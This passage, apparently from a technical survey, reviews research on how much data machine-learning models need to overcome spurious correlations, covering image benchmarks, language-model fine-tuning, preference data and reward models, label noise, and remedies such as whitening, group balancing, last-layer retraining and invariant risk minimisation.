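The curve reaches half its maximum at p = 1/R, which is 6 marked images in 60,000 if R is 10,000, and 600 if R is 100. It is steep near zero but has no jump. Adding unmarked images lowers p, which dilutes a weak or noisy pattern. But the corner of a handwritten-digit image is almost always black, so a mark there has a very large R, and even tens of thousands of unmarked images do little to dilute it.

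Natural backgrounds can have the same effect. Yang and colleagues used NICO++, a collection of photographs sorted by object and by setting, such as autumn or water. They removed one setting from the training data, put back a few photographs of a single class in that setting, and fine-tuned a pretrained network. In five of nine trials, putting back ten photographs made the network assign other objects in that setting to that class significantly more often. Larger networks did not always learn rare patterns more easily, in contrast to the model-size experiments of Sagawa and colleagues.

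### How many counterexamples does a language model need?

A pretrained model contains many features before it sees a new task. In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) tested whether the ease of extracting those features predicts how many minority examples the model needs. They measured ease by description length, the number of bits needed to transmit a feature's values using a classifier that is trained as the values are sent. A feature that the classifier learns quickly has a short description. The ratio of the spurious feature's description length to the core feature's is above 1 when the core feature is easier to extract.

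They first trained a small network on 200,000 sequences of ten numbers. The spurious feature was the presence of the number 2. When the core feature was the presence of the number 1, the ratio was about 1.3, and the network made no errors once 0.1% of the training examples (200) contained a 2 without a 1. When the core feature was whether the first and last numbers matched, the ratio was 0.001, and the network kept making errors even when a large share of the examples separated the two features.

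The main experiment used 20 datasets in which a model had to recognise grammatical sentences. In one dataset, the core feature was agreement between subject and verb, and the spurious feature was an opening word such as "often". The training sets started with 2,000 sentences, and the share of minority examples ranged from 0% to 50%. For each dataset, Lovering and colleagues recorded the lowest share at which the model's F-score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, exceeded 0.99.

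This share was lower when the core feature was easier to extract relative to the spurious feature. The rank correlation was −0.82 for the language model BERT, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. When the core feature was the easier one, models used it even if no training example separated the two. These results fit the earlier theory, in which a spurious feature has an advantage when it takes less weight or training time to use.

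The researchers chose the cutoff of 0.99, so it is not evidence of an abrupt change. The training sets were also of similar size, so the design can't separate the effect of the share of minority examples from the effect of their number. Lovering and colleagues note that they did not show that extractability causes the difference. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) extends the finding to models that learn from rewards.

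In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) varied the amount of pretraining data instead. They trained 12 versions of the language model RoBERTa on 1 million to 1 billion words and compared them with the public version, which they estimated was trained on about 30 billion. They then fine-tuned each model on 20 tasks in which a linguistic feature and a surface feature both predicted the label. For instance, every sentence in one class might have a main verb ending in "-ing" and contain the word "the".

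Each fine-tuning set had about 10,000 sentences, of which 0%, 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% followed the linguistic feature but contradicted the surface one. The test sentences always set the two features against each other. This table shows how many counterexamples it took before the linguistic feature generally won:

| Pretraining words | Counterexamples needed per 10,000 sentences |
|---|---|
| 1 million | More than 100 |
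| 10 million | 30 to 100 |
| 100 million | 30 to 100 |
| 1 billion | 10 to 30 |
| About 30 billion | Near zero, but with mixed results |

A hundredfold increase in text, from 10 million to 1 billion words, reduced the number needed by a factor of roughly three. Most of the models, including many with little pretraining, could learn the linguistic features when no other feature competed with them. More text therefore mainly changed which feature the models preferred. However, the models trained on more text were also larger, so the experiment does not fully isolate the effect of data.

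Warstadt and colleagues call the switch from surface to linguistic features a phase transition. This switch is the closest thing to a threshold in these language experiments, but with only four levels of counterexamples, the change could be sudden or spread over a threefold range. The switch also depended on the surface feature. Without any counterexamples, most models ignored sentence length but strongly preferred capitalisation. When the linguistic feature was an irregular past-tense verb and the surface feature was capitalisation, the public model needed 10 counterexamples to switch, while the models trained on 100 million and 1 billion words needed 100.

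### When more fine-tuning data increase reliance

A model that prefers the core feature after pretraining can lose that preference during fine-tuning. Utama, Moosavi and colleagues (2021) studied this in *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning*, using tasks that compare two sentences, such as MNLI, where the model decides whether the first sentence implies the second. When the two sentences share all their words, the first usually does imply the second, so word overlap is a useful shortcut. The shortcut fails on pairs like "the cat chased the mouse" and "the mouse chased the cat", which share all their words although the first does not imply the second.

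*Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* (2020) suggests that the overlap shortcut arose because crowd workers, to save effort, reused words from a given sentence when they wrote one that it implied. The shortcut almost never gives a wrong answer in the MNLI training set, so few examples there could train a model not to use it.

Utama and colleagues presented each task as a fill-in-the-blank question, which lets a pretrained model answer before it has seen any labelled examples. They then fine-tuned RoBERTa on 16 to 512 examples per label, using five random samples at each size. For each task they also tested the model on a challenge set containing examples where the overlap rule fails. The scores below are accuracies, except on the question-pair task, where they are F-scores out of 100:

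| Task and challenge set | Ordinary score: no examples / 512 per label | Challenge score: no examples / 512 per label |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI, with HANS | 51.1 / 84.3 | 62.6 / 54.8 |
| Question pairs, with PAWS | 35.4 / 82.1 | 51.8 / 29.6 |
| SNLI, with Scramble | 49.7 / 88.1 | 64.7 / 50.1 |

The ordinary scores improved rapidly while the challenge scores fell. The averages partly hide how strongly the models came to use the shortcut, because it gives the right answer on half of the HANS examples, so a model that always used it would score 50% overall. On the word-overlap part of HANS, accuracy rose to 100% where the shortcut gives the right answer and fell below 10% where it gives the wrong one.

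The reliance grew gradually, with no clear threshold. Changing the number of training passes did not change the pattern, so Utama and colleagues attribute the growth to the number of examples. More examples probably increase the reliance because fine-tuning moves the model from its pretrained solution towards the one that the new data favour, and a larger sample moves it further. They tested at most 512 examples per label, so their results don't show whether a much larger set with more counterexamples would reverse the trend.

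Longer training may have a different effect on standard, much larger datasets. *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training* (2022) measured reliance as the gap in performance between examples that follow the overlap rule and examples that break it. Larger models and longer training both reduced this reliance. Longer training can teach a model to abandon the shortcut only if the data contain some counterexamples, which may be why it helped on the larger datasets but not in the small samples of Utama and colleagues.

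### Label noise on photographs

Mislabelled examples can greatly reduce worst-group accuracy on real images. When Qiao and Low randomly changed 10% of the training labels, ERM's worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 61.4% on Waterbirds and from 88.1% to 63.1% on CelebA. They fine-tuned a pretrained 50-layer network and chose its settings using a small validation set from the test distribution.

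This version of ERM gave each of the four groups equal weight, so it started far above the 60.0% that Sagawa and colleagues reported for ordinary ERM on Waterbirds. Qiao and Low also tested a more realistic version of each dataset, in which the only group information available during training is that the images come from two environments with slightly different proportions of minority examples.

They compared ERM with IRM and three other methods. Mixup trains on blends of two examples, GroupDRO gives more weight to the group or environment with the highest loss, and V-REx penalises differences in loss between environments. Each cell gives worst-group accuracy without and with 10% label noise:

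| Method | Waterbirds, four groups | Waterbirds, two environments | CelebA, four groups | CelebA, two environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 86.7 / 61.4 | 81.5 / 64.6 | 88.1 / 63.1 | 71.7 / 65.4 |
| Mixup | 88.0 / 56.9 | 79.8 / 61.8 | 86.9 / 61.7 | 71.1 / 64.6 |
| GroupDRO | 84.9 / 61.9 | 82.6 / 65.6 | 87.6 / 63.0 | 71.9 / 61.7 |
| IRM | 87.0 / 58.8 | 78.5 / 63.3 | 88.0 / 59.3 | 75.4 / 62.4 |
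| V-REx | 87.4 / 59.2 | 78.3 / 66.6 | 89.3 / 60.2 | 73.9 / 69.9 |

No method designed for distribution shift has a consistent advantage. With noisy labels, V-REx does best in both two-environment versions but does worse than ERM when the four groups are known. On four other datasets, where the test images come from a new domain such as a different artistic style, Mixup does best and ERM is close behind.

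The table also shows that label noise removes the benefit of knowing the groups. Balancing the four groups on CelebA improves ERM by 16 points without noise, but with noise it leaves ERM 2 points worse than using two environments. This resembles the earlier result that reweighting loses its effect when a model fits every example, although Qiao and Low do not test whether that explains the lost benefit.

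On Colored MNIST, by contrast, IRM and V-REx clearly outperformed ERM as label noise increased, because they memorised fewer of the wrong labels. Qiao and Low offer three reasons why this advantage did not carry over to photographs:

- Pretraining and data augmentation shorten training, which leaves less time to memorise wrong labels. On Waterbirds, they found that all the methods memorised less, even with p_maj above 0.95.
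- The spurious feature may not be easier to learn than the core. In CelebA, gender could be harder to recognise than blond hair, whereas colour in Colored MNIST is very easy to learn.
- The environments may be too similar for IRM and V-REx to tell which feature is stable. The strength of the spurious correlation differs by 10 percentage points between the Colored MNIST environments, but by less than 2 in the two-environment versions of Waterbirds and CelebA.

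These explanations could plausibly explain why ERM does no worse than the other methods, but not why all the methods lose so much accuracy. The first also makes that loss harder to attribute to memorisation. Like the satellite-image experiment described earlier, these benchmarks vary label noise at a fixed sample size, so Qiao and Low's evidence that more data reduce the damage comes from their simulation.

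### Preference data and reward models

Developers often train language models on preference data, in which a person or another model picks the better of two responses. A reward model learns to give the chosen response a higher score, and the language model then learns to produce high-scoring responses. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs. Length, a confident tone and agreement with the user are typical spurious features in this data, because they can accompany a good response without making it better.

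Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, analyse DPO for a model that scores responses by a weighted sum of features. Training then amounts to logistic regression on the difference between the chosen and the rejected response. While differences in score are small, the weights with unlimited data satisfy

Σθ = (2/β)·μ.

Here θ is the change in the weights from the starting model, μ is the average feature difference, Σ is the matrix of average products of those differences, and β controls how closely the model stays to its starting point.

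These equations are the same as those of the two-feature classification model, except for the factor 2/β. Suppose the chosen response is longer in 60% of pairs (a correlation of 0.2), the core noise is 1, and the spurious noise is 0. The weight on length is then 21% of the weight on quality. The number of pairs does not appear in the equations, and Moya and colleagues conclude that more data from the same distribution cannot remove the reliance.

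They prove that the spurious weight is "generically" nonzero if chosen and rejected responses differ in average length, or if length is correlated with quality. But if annotators judge only by quality, and their choices have the kind of randomness that DPO assumes, these two effects cancel exactly and length gets no weight. As in ordinary classification, length gets weight only if it adds information.

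In practice, the spurious feature often does add information, because annotators respond to it directly. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that output length affects people's judgements, and that agreement with the user's beliefs is among the best predictors of which response they prefer. Work it cites found that reinforcement learning greatly amplifies a slight preference for length in the data. A reward model's small weight on length may do little harm for responses of ordinary length, but a language model that optimises the reward can keep making its responses longer.

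Reward models can also rely on such features more than people do. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested this with pairs of responses that differed mainly in one feature, such as redundant phrases that the researchers had added to one response. On average, these features correlated at +0.36 with trained models' preferences but at −0.12 with people's. The study links the models' reliance to differences between chosen and rejected responses in their training data.

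How developers collect preference pairs may matter more than how many they collect. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) compares preference data from two language models with data from a larger pool of models and a separate judge. During DPO training, the share of pairs that the model ranked correctly differed by about 27% between the two datasets. The paper attributes the gap to extra spurious signals in the two-model data. If one model writes all the preferred responses, its style predicts the label, and collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't remove that correlation. The gap is only indirect evidence because the datasets could also differ in label noise.

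In the chest X-ray experiments, adding a second source often did harm, but combining hospitals there made the source more informative about the label. A larger pool of language models makes each model's style less informative, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) varied how much of the preference data used for training was contaminated with sycophancy, a tendency to flatter or agree with the user. On natural examples, the standard reward model was generally the least accurate of the models compared, particularly when contamination was high.

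### Language models in 2025 and 2026

More spurious training data does not always make a language model less accurate. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters on data in which either 10% or 90% of the examples contained a spurious pattern. In one dataset, correct answers included an irrelevant date. In another, the answers to all the arithmetic problems lay between 1 and 5. They compared supervised fine-tuning, which imitates good answers, with DPO and KTO, which learn from preferences.

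Across 162 trained models, the higher share sometimes lowered accuracy sharply, especially when the preferred response to questions about a document was always "no answer". In arithmetic, accuracy often stayed about the same or rose slightly. The two preference methods did better in arithmetic, while supervised fine-tuning usually did better on questions about documents, where its accuracy was about 40% to 48% and theirs was 30% to 34%. Larger models may have been more robust, but the evidence was inconclusive. The study tested only two shares, which is too few to reveal a threshold. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* tested six shares, from 0% to 100%, and the trade-off described earlier was gradual.

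Examples in a prompt can also change how much a model relies on each feature, though the model doesn't learn new weights as it would through ERM. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), language models predicted students' grades from their habits. Without examples, longer reasoning led models to rely less on study hours, the most useful feature, and more on sleep and stress. When the prompt included a few students with their actual grades, the predictions followed study hours more closely. The models often did this by finding the most similar students in the prompt.

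Reliance on accidental cues was still widespread in leading models at the start of 2026. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) built an automated search for prompts that trigger a normal behaviour in the wrong context. The search starts with random combinations of prompt features, such as a topic or a style of phrasing, and repeatedly favours those that cause the worst failures. When asked "Is 5+8=13?", for instance, Claude Haiku 4.5 said this was incorrect, then gave 13 as the correct answer.

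The search produced 75 prompts for each model and behaviour. The share that triggered an unjustified contradiction was 52% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 23% for GPT-5.1, 12% for Gemini 3 and 9% for Claude Opus 4.5. These are not failure rates in ordinary use, because the search selects prompts that cause trouble. When Murray and colleagues rephrased the prompts and sampled many new responses, the failure rates fell only slightly, so the failures did not depend much on the exact wording.

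They traced many such failures in Tülu 3, a model with public training data, to unbalanced or narrow parts of that data. For instance, if the coding examples use unusually formal language, the model may learn to treat formal language as a request for code. Adding more coding examples in the same style would not correct this, because the data would still lack formal requests for anything other than code.

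## Which changes to data or training reduce the number of samples needed?

Balancing the groups has the strongest experimental support of the known remedies. It removes the correlation that makes the spurious feature useful. Often only the last layer of a network needs to be trained on balanced data, and several hundred examples can be enough. Whitening the inputs needs no extra labels, but it removes only the training method's bias toward high-variance features. Methods that compare several training environments can remove a real correlation without group labels if the correlation differs enough between environments.

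### Whitening and high-variance features

When several classifiers fit the data, the max-margin one favours features that vary widely. Let s_k be the variance of the data along main direction k, and v_k the standard deviation that this direction contributes to the model's score. The squared length of the weights is then

Σ v_k²/s_k.

A direction with variance 25 needs only 1/25 of the squared weight that a direction with variance 1 needs to have the same effect on the score. Whitening removes this advantage by rescaling the data so that every direction has variance 1, which turns the sum into Σ v_k². Scaling each coordinate separately to variance 1 would not remove it, because a hundred background pixels that turn blue together would still form one direction with variance 100.

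After whitening, the max-margin classifier minimises the average squared margin while keeping every margin at 1 or more, so it avoids margins larger than necessary. If the core and background are noise-free and there are fewer coordinates than examples, only the core can give every example the same margin, and Holstege and colleagues prove that the whitened classifier uses the core alone. The simulation of Puli and colleagues, with 1,000 examples and 300 coordinates, meets these conditions. Ordinary training misclassified about 70% of minority examples in that simulation, and whitening would fix this without more data.

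With noisy features and more nuisance coordinates than examples, the result is less favourable. Theorem 1 of Holstege and colleagues covers the synthetic model of Sagawa and colleagues when both noise variances equal σ² and the spurious feature is multiplied by a scale B. The sample size n and the number of nuisance coordinates d_N grow together, with d_N/n approaching a constant ψ above 1. The whitened weights then approach

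w_c = (1 + σ² − ρ²)/((1 + σ²)² − ρ²)

w_s = ρσ²/(B·((1 + σ²)² − ρ²)).

For B = 1, these are the population least-squares weights of the two-feature model. With σ² = 1 and ρ = 0.8, they are again 0.405 and 0.238. A different B changes w_s but not the background's effect on the score. Whitening therefore removes the preference for a feature with a large scale, but not the reliance that comes from the real correlation.

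The theorem also gives the size of the nuisance weights. They add noise of variance τ²/(ψ − 1) to the score, where τ² is the share of the label's variance that the two features leave unexplained. In the same example τ² is 0.405, and the error rates follow from the normal distribution:

| Nuisance coordinates per example | Added noise variance | Majority error | Minority error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.04 | 10.6% | 37.3% |
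| 2 | 0.40 | 20.8% | 41.7% |
| 1.1 | 4.0 | 37.8% | 46.8% |

As ψ approaches 1, the added noise variance grows without limit and both error rates approach 50%. The growth in variance resembles the error peak near n = d in linear regression. When there are about as many nuisance coordinates as examples, some directions have almost no variance in the sample, and whitening magnifies these directions enough for the classifier to use them to fit the labels. Holstege and colleagues saw this failure in simulation and usually avoid it with a shrinkage estimator, which adjusts the sample variances before rescaling.

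These are limits for large samples, and the proof also shows what happens before the limit. Whitening with the sample covariance gives the core and spurious features roughly the weights of ridge regression with penalty

(q/n)·(1 − n/d_N),

where q is the squared length of an example's nuisance part. Take the settings of the published simulation, with q = 400, B = 5, σ² = 0.01 and p_maj = 0.9, and let there be two nuisance coordinates per example. The background then affects the score 44% as much as the core does at n = 1,000, 6% as much at n = 10,000 and 2% as much in the limit. If nuisance coordinates vastly outnumber the 1,000 examples, the figure is about 85% with or without whitening, because the ordinary max-margin classifier already gives nearly every example a margin of 1.

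In the simulation, which used 1,000 examples and the shrinkage estimator, whitening gave almost perfect worst-group accuracy when there were fewer nuisance coordinates than examples, and clearly beat ERM when there were more. On real data, Holstege and colleagues whitened the features that fine-tuned networks pass to their last layer. Worst-group accuracy rose by 13.5 percentage points on Waterbirds and also rose significantly on CelebA, but not on MultiNLI.

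The method needs no extra labels and little computation. It does require the spurious feature to be the one with high variance, which may not be true of the negation words that act as the spurious feature in MultiNLI. It also needs some examples in which core and background differ. If the background feature equals 5y in every training image, as in the earlier example, core and background vary along a single direction, and whitening leaves the background's 96% share of the score unchanged.

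### Upweighting and subsampling

Balancing the groups directly reduces the correlation between the spurious feature and the label. Upweighting gives minority examples more weight in the loss, while subsampling discards majority examples until all groups are the same size. As explained earlier, upweighting leaves the max-margin solution unchanged, so only subsampling has a lasting effect on a model that fits every training example.

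The memorisation calculation shows how much subsampling can help. With 3,000 examples, a core noise of 1 and a noise-free background, the max-margin classifier got 58% of minority examples wrong. Keeping only 150 examples from each of the four groups, a fifth of the data, leaves the background uncorrelated with the label, so it no longer helps predict the label. Minority error falls to 15.9%. But majority error rises from 1.4% to 15.9%, which raises average in-distribution error from about 7% to 15.9%.

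Sagawa and colleagues found a similar benefit on images, using only 3.4% of CelebA and 4.6% of Waterbirds. On CelebA, a large network trained on the subsample had a worst-group error of 15.1% and an average error of 11.1%. The best small network, trained on all the data with upweighting, had errors of 25.6% and 11.3%. Subsampling also reversed the effect of model size, so larger models had lower average and worst-group errors.

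Discarding data makes the fitted weights noisier. In linear regression with 99 nuisance coordinates and label noise of variance 1, cutting 10,000 examples to 460 raises the squared length of the weights that those coordinates receive by chance from 0.01 to 0.28. Discarding data probably does the most harm when the core features are hard to learn. On MultiNLI, balancing the six groups by subsampling keeps about 9,100 of 206,000 sentence pairs. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) compiled a comparison in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* in which worst-group accuracy is 65.9% for ERM, 68.9% for subsampling and 77.7% for GroupDRO, which keeps all the data.

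Upweighting wastes less data than subsampling if a strong penalty, early stopping or a small model prevents interpolation. A standard measure of a weighted sample's effective size is (Σu_i)²/Σu_i², where u_i is the weight of example i. Giving the four Waterbirds groups equal total weight yields an effective size of about 650 images, compared with 224 after subsampling. For CelebA, the figures are about 20,000 and 5,500.

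Both methods need a group label for every training image, and both depend mainly on the size of the smallest group. Waterbirds has 56 images of waterbirds on land, so adding another 56 would double the balanced subsample to 448 images. Doubling it by collecting images at the original proportions would take about 4,800 more.

### Retraining only the last layer

A network may need balanced data only for its final step, as in the last-layer refitting by Kirichenko and colleagues described earlier. They take the balanced set from the validation data, keeping the whole of the smallest group and an equal number from each of the others. Accuracy changed as follows:

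| Dataset | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, retrained | Average, ERM | Average, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

The smallest validation group has 182 images in CelebA and 613 sentence pairs in MultiNLI, so a balanced set has 728 images or 3,678 pairs, respectively. Kirichenko and colleagues average the weights learned from ten random balanced sets, so the procedure uses more majority examples than one set contains. These set sizes were sufficient, but they may not be the minimum.

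When the balanced set is small, there are again more features than examples. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore use an L1 penalty, which lets the new layer ignore irrelevant features. In Holstege and colleagues' Waterbirds validation split, the smallest group had only 13 images, so a set balanced across the four groups had 52. Whitening significantly improved last-layer retraining on Waterbirds, but not on CelebA or MultiNLI, where the balanced sets were much larger. The difference in set size may explain this, although the datasets also differ in other ways.

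Retraining can work only if the earlier layers contain the core feature. In one version of Waterbirds with no minority images, a pretrained network classified only 38.4% of its worst group correctly. The same network reached 94% when a plain grey background replaced the scenery, so it already had the features needed to recognise the birds. Small networks without pretraining did worse in the hardest case, where a digit always matched the label and the core feature was whether a photograph showed a car or a truck. After retraining on balanced data, their accuracy was still well below what the photographs allow, but it came close when the correlation between digit and label was 99% instead of 100%.

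Some studies reported gains from retraining the last layer even on held-out data with the same imbalance as the training set. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the retraining caused these gains. The experiments varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1 in both the training and held-out sets, while keeping the amount of data fixed. For a fair comparison, the ERM networks also trained on the held-out examples. Retraining generally beat ERM only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set, and it did worse than ERM when the held-out set was less balanced.

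More held-out data in the original proportions would therefore do little to reduce reliance. Retraining only the last layer gave about the same worst-group accuracy as training the whole network at the same group ratio, so balancing the small held-out set achieves most of what balancing the full training set would. On MultiNLI, however, worst-group accuracy fell as the groups approached equal size, so equal groups are not always best.

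Without group labels, one can balance the classes or give more weight to held-out examples that the first network gets wrong, many of which come from the minority. Hill and colleagues attribute the success of both approaches to an indirect improvement in group balance. The examples should also be new to the network. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) found that class-balanced retraining needed held-out data to reach its best worst-group accuracy. This makes sense if the network has already memorised its minority training examples, because the new layer can then fit them with little use of the core features.

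### How invariant risk minimisation resists wrong labels

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) replaces group labels with environment labels, and its penalty also makes memorisation harder. Consider an example labelled +1. Let φ be the model's score and P = 1/(1 + e^(−φ)) the probability it assigns to that label. Qiao and Low show that, if one treats the example on its own, the IRM gradient equals the ERM gradient multiplied by

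1 − 2λφ(1 − P)(1 − φP),

where λ is the strength of the IRM penalty. At λ = 100, the multiplier is negative for scores between about 0.01 and 1.26. In that range, a training step lowers the model's confidence in the recorded label instead of raising it. A network that starts out unsure about a mislabelled example therefore has difficulty memorising it.

Qiao and Low describe the multiplier as negative above a threshold, but their formula makes it positive again once P exceeds about 78%. Beyond that point the penalty pushes the score higher. The penalty therefore hinders memorisation but does not limit confidence, and it is almost zero for a network that has fully memorised its data. Qiao and Low acknowledge that complete memorisation remains a local minimum of the IRM objective.

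The single-example formula also treats right and wrong labels alike. The actual penalty uses the slope of the loss averaged over an environment, and right and wrong labels have opposite effects on that average. If a quarter of the labels are wrong and the network is 75% confident in the correct class on every example, these effects cancel and the penalty is zero. Memorising some of the wrong labels upsets this balance, so the penalty favours confidence that matches the fraction of correct labels.

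Qiao and Low trained models on Colored MNIST with 25% of the labels flipped, extending training from 5,000 to 20,000 steps. IRM and V-REx still memorised few of the wrong labels, while ERM, Mixup and GroupDRO memorised many. GroupDRO had looked more resistant in the shorter runs, so it apparently only delayed memorisation.

A method that resists wrong labels may still need many examples. IRM clearly outperformed ERM in the anti-causal experiments of Ahuja and colleagues only with more than 5,000 examples, and it had no consistent advantage on photographs.

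### How much data does it take to identify the core?

*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* asks how well any method could do. In its model, the core is a k-dimensional part of a d-dimensional Gaussian input, and a learner sees n examples from each of m environments. If the environments are diverse enough, the best achievable squared distance between the estimated and true core subspaces is, on average, of order

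k(d − k)/(n·m).

This is a minimax rate, the lowest worst-case error that a method can guarantee under the assumptions. The numerator is the number of parameters needed to specify a k-dimensional subspace. For a single core direction it is d − 1, about the number of weights in an ordinary regression, so separating core from spurious features need not take many more examples than fitting a regression. However, the theorem assumes that any small error in the estimated subspace produces a detectable difference between environments, which is often hard to satisfy in practice.

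A second theorem makes the dependence on diversity explicit. Suppose that the spurious coordinates equal the label times an environment-specific factor, plus noise, and let γ measure how much these factors differ. The critical number of examples per environment is proportional to

k(d − k)/(m·γ²).

Halving γ quadruples the data required. If the factors are the same in every environment, no amount of data can identify the core by comparing environments. The paper calls the critical number of samples a phase transition because every method has a substantial worst-case error well below it, while some method has an error proportional to 1/n well above it. Both results could hold even if the error fell smoothly, so the theorem does not establish a sudden jump.

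The number of environments can be a greater obstacle than the number of examples. The theorem requires the environments to differ in every spurious direction, which takes at least d − k + 1 environments, where d is the number of coordinates and k is the number of core ones. With 20 coordinates, 4 of them core, the minimum is 17. With the 2,048 features of a typical image network, it would be about 2,000. Fewer can suffice if the spurious variation has a simpler structure.

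In simulations, raising γ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of core coordinates that the method found from 20% to 100%. Collecting ten times as many examples increased it from 70% to 100%. The evidence from photographs is weaker. On Waterbirds, ERM's worst-group accuracy rose from 68% to 84% in the paper's "high-diversity" setting, but that setting also removed the shared correlation between bird and background, which would help ERM even without greater diversity.

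On ColoredMNIST, the amount of data mattered more than the choice of method. Going from 500 to 2,000 examples raised ERM's accuracy under shift by 21 percentage points. With 500 examples, IRM was only 3 points more accurate than ERM, and a method that explicitly suppresses colour was 5.5 points more accurate. With 2,000 examples, these advantages shrank to 1 point and 1.5 points.

Some problems may also take too much computation to solve, even with enough data. The paper constructs cases, with one core direction and as few as two environments, where exhaustive search succeeds with a moderate number of examples. If an algorithm whose running time grows only polynomially with problem size succeeded on them, it would contradict an assumption that finding a sparse predictive direction is hard. That assumption is motivated by the planted clique problem, a standard hard problem about finding a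 hidden group in a random network, but it does not follow from that problem's difficulty.

The construction takes a prediction problem that is hard by assumption and adds one spurious coordinate. The problem would still be hard without that coordinate, because the difficulty lies in finding the core coordinates among many nuisance coordinates. The theorem therefore does not show that spurious correlations themselves make the problem computationally hard. In easier cases, fast methods can come close to the best rate, for example when each core coordinate has a stable correlation with the label and each spurious coordinate does not.

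In separate simulations with 20 coordinates, exhaustive search needed up to 27 times fewer examples than the best fast method. Choosing 4 of 20 coordinates requires checking only 4,845 combinations, so extra computation can replace some of the data when the problem is small. With hundreds of coordinates, exhaustive search becomes impractical.

### When differences between domains are enough for ERM

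ERM can sometimes benefit from varied environments without any penalty or environment labels. Zheng and Teng (2026), in *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction*, argue that large differences between training environments bring ERM close to a model that works in all of them.

Their regression example has the same structure as that of Arjovsky and colleagues, with one feature that causes the label and one that is an effect of it. The label noise has variance 1 in every domain, while the noise in the effect varies. With three domains whose effect noise has variances 1, 2 and 3, ERM on the pooled data puts a weight of 0.33 on the effect. With thirty domains and variances from 1 to 30, the weight is 0.06. But the average variance also rose, from 2 to 15.5, and a single domain with a variance of 15.5 would give the same weight, so the improvement comes from the spurious feature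 being less informative, not from the differences between domains.

Zheng and Teng's theorems do not close this gap. They bound the share of domains in which a model is far from the ideal one, and the bound shrinks as α, a cap on the differences between domains, increases. But α can be large even when the domains are identical, so the bound does not show whether real differences help. The bound is also claimed to hold for any estimate, including one that ignores the data, which cannot be right in general. Zheng and Teng acknowledge that the theorems leave out the number of examples per domain.

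Their experiments on Colored MNIST are more informative. Colour matched the label in 90% of examples in one training domain, 80% in the other and 10% in the test domain. Empirical risk minimization (ERM) was 28.3% accurate in the test domain. Lowering the match in the second training domain to 50% raised ERM's test-domain accuracy to 49.5% but reduced its accuracy in the 90% domain from 83.6% to 76.3%. The same change raised the test-domain accuracy of invariant risk minimization (IRM) even more, from 15.2% to 57.4%.

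ERM improved because colour predicts the label less well than the digit does in the altered mixture, whereas colour was the better predictor in the original, as shown earlier. Across the pooled examples of the altered mixture, colour matches the label in only 70% of cases and the digit in 75%. The best classifier therefore relies on the digit instead of colour, and would be 75% accurate in every domain.

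ERM's 49.5% is far below that, so the population solution cannot explain the remaining errors. A network given only grey digits reached 64.5%, which suggests that about 10 points of the shortfall are unrelated to colour. The other 15 points come from a reliance on colour that the best classifier for this mixture would not have. More data or less memorisation could reduce that reliance.
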